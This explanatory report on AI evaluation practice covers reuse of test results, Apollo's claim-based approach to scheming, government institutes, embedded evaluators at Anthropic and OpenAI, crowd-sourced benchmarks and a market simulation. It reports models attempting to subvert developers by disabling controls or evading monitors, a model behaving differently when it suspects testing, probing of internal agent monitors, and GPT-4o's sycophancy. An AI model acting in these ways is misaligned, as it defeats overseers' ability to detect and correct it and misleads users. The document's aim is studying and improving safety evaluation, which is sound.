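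- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in the models' design, capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

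The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out, and the company must know the model well. If the conditions hold, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk.

The condition on scores can miss a real increase if the test is small. If each model answers a separate sample of 500 questions and gets about half of them right, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about six percentage points, so a real increase of five points would probably not be statistically significant. A company that looks only for a significant increase therefore benefits from running a small test. A safer rule is to set a tolerable increase in advance, say two points, and require the upper confidence limit on the difference to fall below it. A small test makes this rule harder to meet because it widens the margin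 of error. Giving both models the same questions narrows the margin because they tend to fail the same ones.

Small changes can also accumulate. If ten successive models each score one point higher than the last, each looks similar to its predecessor, but the tenth scores ten points above the model that evaluators originally tested. Comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one reveals the accumulated change.

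A third difficulty is that models with similar capabilities may behave differently. OpenAI's replay experiment showed that the rates of some kinds of misbehaviour can change substantially from one model to the next. An apparent improvement may also not be real. Apollo Research found that Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less often than its predecessors, but its outputs also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, which reduced Apollo's confidence in the finding.

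A model can also need new tests even if it hasn't changed. In an early account of its work, AISI listed events that should lead to retesting. The developer causes some of them, for example by adding web search, letting the model read longer texts at once, or allowing customers to fine-tune it. Others happen elsewhere, such as when someone releases better software for running agents or finds a new way around safeguards. A company that reuses old results has to watch for both kinds of event.

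### Starting from a developer's claim

Instead of starting from a list of risks, an evaluator can start from what the developer says about its model and look for evidence against it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, proposes assessments built on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. The next day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applied the idea to models that try to subvert their developers, for instance by disabling the means of controlling them or their successors. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make four claims before it can safely continue:

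1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attacks by testers suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. For the first, an evaluator could look for training tasks that rewarded a model for evading a monitor. For the second, the evaluator could build harder tests than the developer's own. The third calls for a search of internal records. For the fourth, the evaluator could plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the monitors catch.

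The claims also depend on one another. Suppose a company's records contain ten subversion attempts by models, and a search has a 30% chance of catching each one. The search will find at least one about 97% of the time. If there was only one attempt, the search will probably miss it. An empty search is therefore good evidence that subversion wasn't frequent, but poor evidence that it never happened. The strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate, which is the subject of the fourth claim.

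Working from claims keeps evaluators from running tests whose results don't answer a specific question. OpenAI likewise says in its advice on outside evaluations that the most useful reports specify which claim the set-up was designed to test. The disadvantage is that the developer largely decides what to claim, so if a company says nothing about how its model affects lonely teenagers, the evaluator has no claim about that to test.

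### Government institutes and their network

Checking such claims takes several kinds of organisation. Government institutes such as AISI can draw on national security expertise, and developers have given them access to models before release, sometimes including versions without the usual safeguards. In Britain this access depends on voluntary agreements, whereas the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access for its own evaluations.

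The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Kenya. If they test in the same way, one member can use another's results instead of repeating the work. In July 2026, the network completed its first guidance, for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. NAAIMES asks them to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, to read some of the benchmark's questions, and to check that it is still hard enough to distinguish between good models. It also asks them to grade every model the same way, but they may vary the prompts when they want to find out what each model can do. Finally, it recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

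The guidance covers only part of the institutes' work. It leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), tests of agents and propensities, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks, although judgements about severe risks mostly rest on these methods. The network plans to cover agents next. It still considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, so an evaluator who uses a ten-item test cannot yet cite an international standard that accepts it.

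NAAIMES warns that once evaluators decide to grade with software, they tend to measure qualities that software can score, even if those are only stand-ins for what they care about. The guidance therefore says that evaluators should justify automated grading for each test.

Institutes do not publish everything they find. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, asks evaluators to report enough for readers to understand and trust a result. In AISI's summary of the Canadian position, evaluators should be as open as possible about aims and methods but withhold test material on weapons and hacking, and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Withholding this information protects the public and keeps the test questions out of training data, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the most sensitive results.

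### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluators have tested models shortly before release, through the same kind of interface that customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this testing could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company developing it before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitors and procedures, which evaluators cannot see through a customer interface.

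Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe the first trial, in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer's investigation at OpenAI, by contrast, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

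Longer arrangements followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

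| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo's four claims about subversion | Six people for four months, with restricted access |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
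| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these companies can simply suppress a report it dislikes. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

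Redaction can still remove most of what a reader would need. In its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR could give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much was withheld, but they have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence they can't see.

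The arrangements at OpenAI have drawn more criticism. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of this (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees with the criticism, and he thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That matters because AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that have no other significant business with AI companies, keep full editorial control, and can be confident of their funding even if their findings are unflattering.

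Charnock and colleagues would go further and have evaluators present continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a way to raise serious concerns with the company's board. An evaluator who leaves after six weeks cannot check whether the company fixed the problems the evaluator found. But an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for years has more to lose by criticising it. This is presumably one reason the open letter asks for several organisations at each company and for protection from retaliation.

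### Tests that anyone can contribute

At the other extreme, researchers with no special access write tests and give them to everyone. BIG-bench gathered its tasks from such researchers. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes for questions and accepted only those that leading models got wrong. Contributors can cover small languages and specialised fields that companies and institutes may overlook. They can also publish everything, but they cannot test unreleased models, and nobody has to act on their results.

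A rule that models must fail each question also lets errors through. Suppose contributors send in 10,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong answer key, and models answer 90% of the sound questions correctly. The filter will keep 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 500 faulty ones, because a model that gives the right answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. About a third of the finished test would then be faulty. This may have happened with the real exam. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

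Once a question is public, it can end up in training data, or developers can train their models on similar questions. Many evaluators therefore keep part of a test private.

### A simulation of how companies respond to tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of private tests in a simulated market with six AI companies, an evaluator, the media, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers, over 40 monthly rounds. Each company's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities, plus noise. Customers' satisfaction is a weighted sum of the same abilities, but with weights that reflect what the customers need.

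The companies cannot see a benchmark's exact weights, so they estimate the weights from their scores and direct their research towards whatever seems to be weighted most. In the simulated tests, reasoning has a weight of about 0.26 and knowledge about 0.16, so the companies' models become better at reasoning than at knowledge. The tests as a whole also give reasoning and coding more weight than customers do, and give too little to communication early in a run and to safety late in it.

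Dave and colleagues then replaced the public tests with private ones whose weights differed somewhat from the published description. In runs where language models played the companies, regulator and funders, the gap between scores and satisfaction shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

For example, suppose a clinical test is meant to give knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning a weight of 0.35, and a model scores 0.4 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning. Its overall score will be 0.65 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.54. If the private questions happen to weight the two equally, it will score 0.60. The model is no more useful to doctors who need medical knowledge, but it scores higher because the private test gives more weight to reasoning, which companies have already worked on.

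Dave and colleagues mostly assume that companies invest in what evaluators measure, so their simulation cannot count as evidence for it. They use the simulation to trace what follows from that assumption. When they applied the private weights to the models' starting abilities, they got the wrong direction for three benchmarks, so the pattern appears only after companies have adapted to the tests. The pattern also depends on which tests exist. In runs where fixed rules replaced the language models, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened if the first benchmarks included a test of specialist knowledge. Dave and colleagues stress that the simulation does not predict any real market. Evaluators could still check whether a private test set rewards the same mix of skills as the public one.

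### Severe risks or everyday harms

If companies work on what evaluators measure, focusing tests on a few catastrophic risks also affects which problems get fixed. Supporters of this focus point out that a society can recover from bad advice but may not recover from a pandemic. Testing for such a risk is useless after the event, whereas everyday harms show up in complaints, lawsuits and usage data, and developers can then correct them. Few experts can judge whether a model would help build a weapon, and if a company asks them to review everything, they will give the worst cases less attention.

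Critics can answer that these corrections come after people have been hurt. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that its usual tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million of the 800 million it then reported, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release.

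Market pressure does not reliably correct such faults either. OpenAI thought training on users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the flattery, because people often like replies that agree with them.

Comparing expected deaths does not settle the dispute. If AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping cause a disaster that kills 100 million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If a billion people use AI and careless medical advice kills one in ten million of them each year, the toll is also 100. Researchers could eventually check the medical figure against records, but nobody can measure the probability of the disaster. Raising that estimate to one in ten thousand would raise the expected toll to 10,000 deaths a year. Much of the dispute is about how to estimate this probability and how much worse a disaster is when there is no recovery from it.

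The current division of work favours severe risks. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they do not cover most harms to customers. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators examine significant incidents of real-world harm as well, and Transluce's evaluation on mental health is one early use of the Forum's standard.

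Everyday harms are less expensive to detect than the scarcity of experts might suggest, so cost is a weaker reason to neglect them. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 will appear about five times in 5,000 replayed conversations, and a judge model can find most of those cases cheaply. Learning how the fault affects people is more expensive. A transcript can show that a model encouraged someone's delusion, but not whether that person was worse off three months later. Finding out would take a study of users that lasts longer than most of the embedded assessments at OpenAI.
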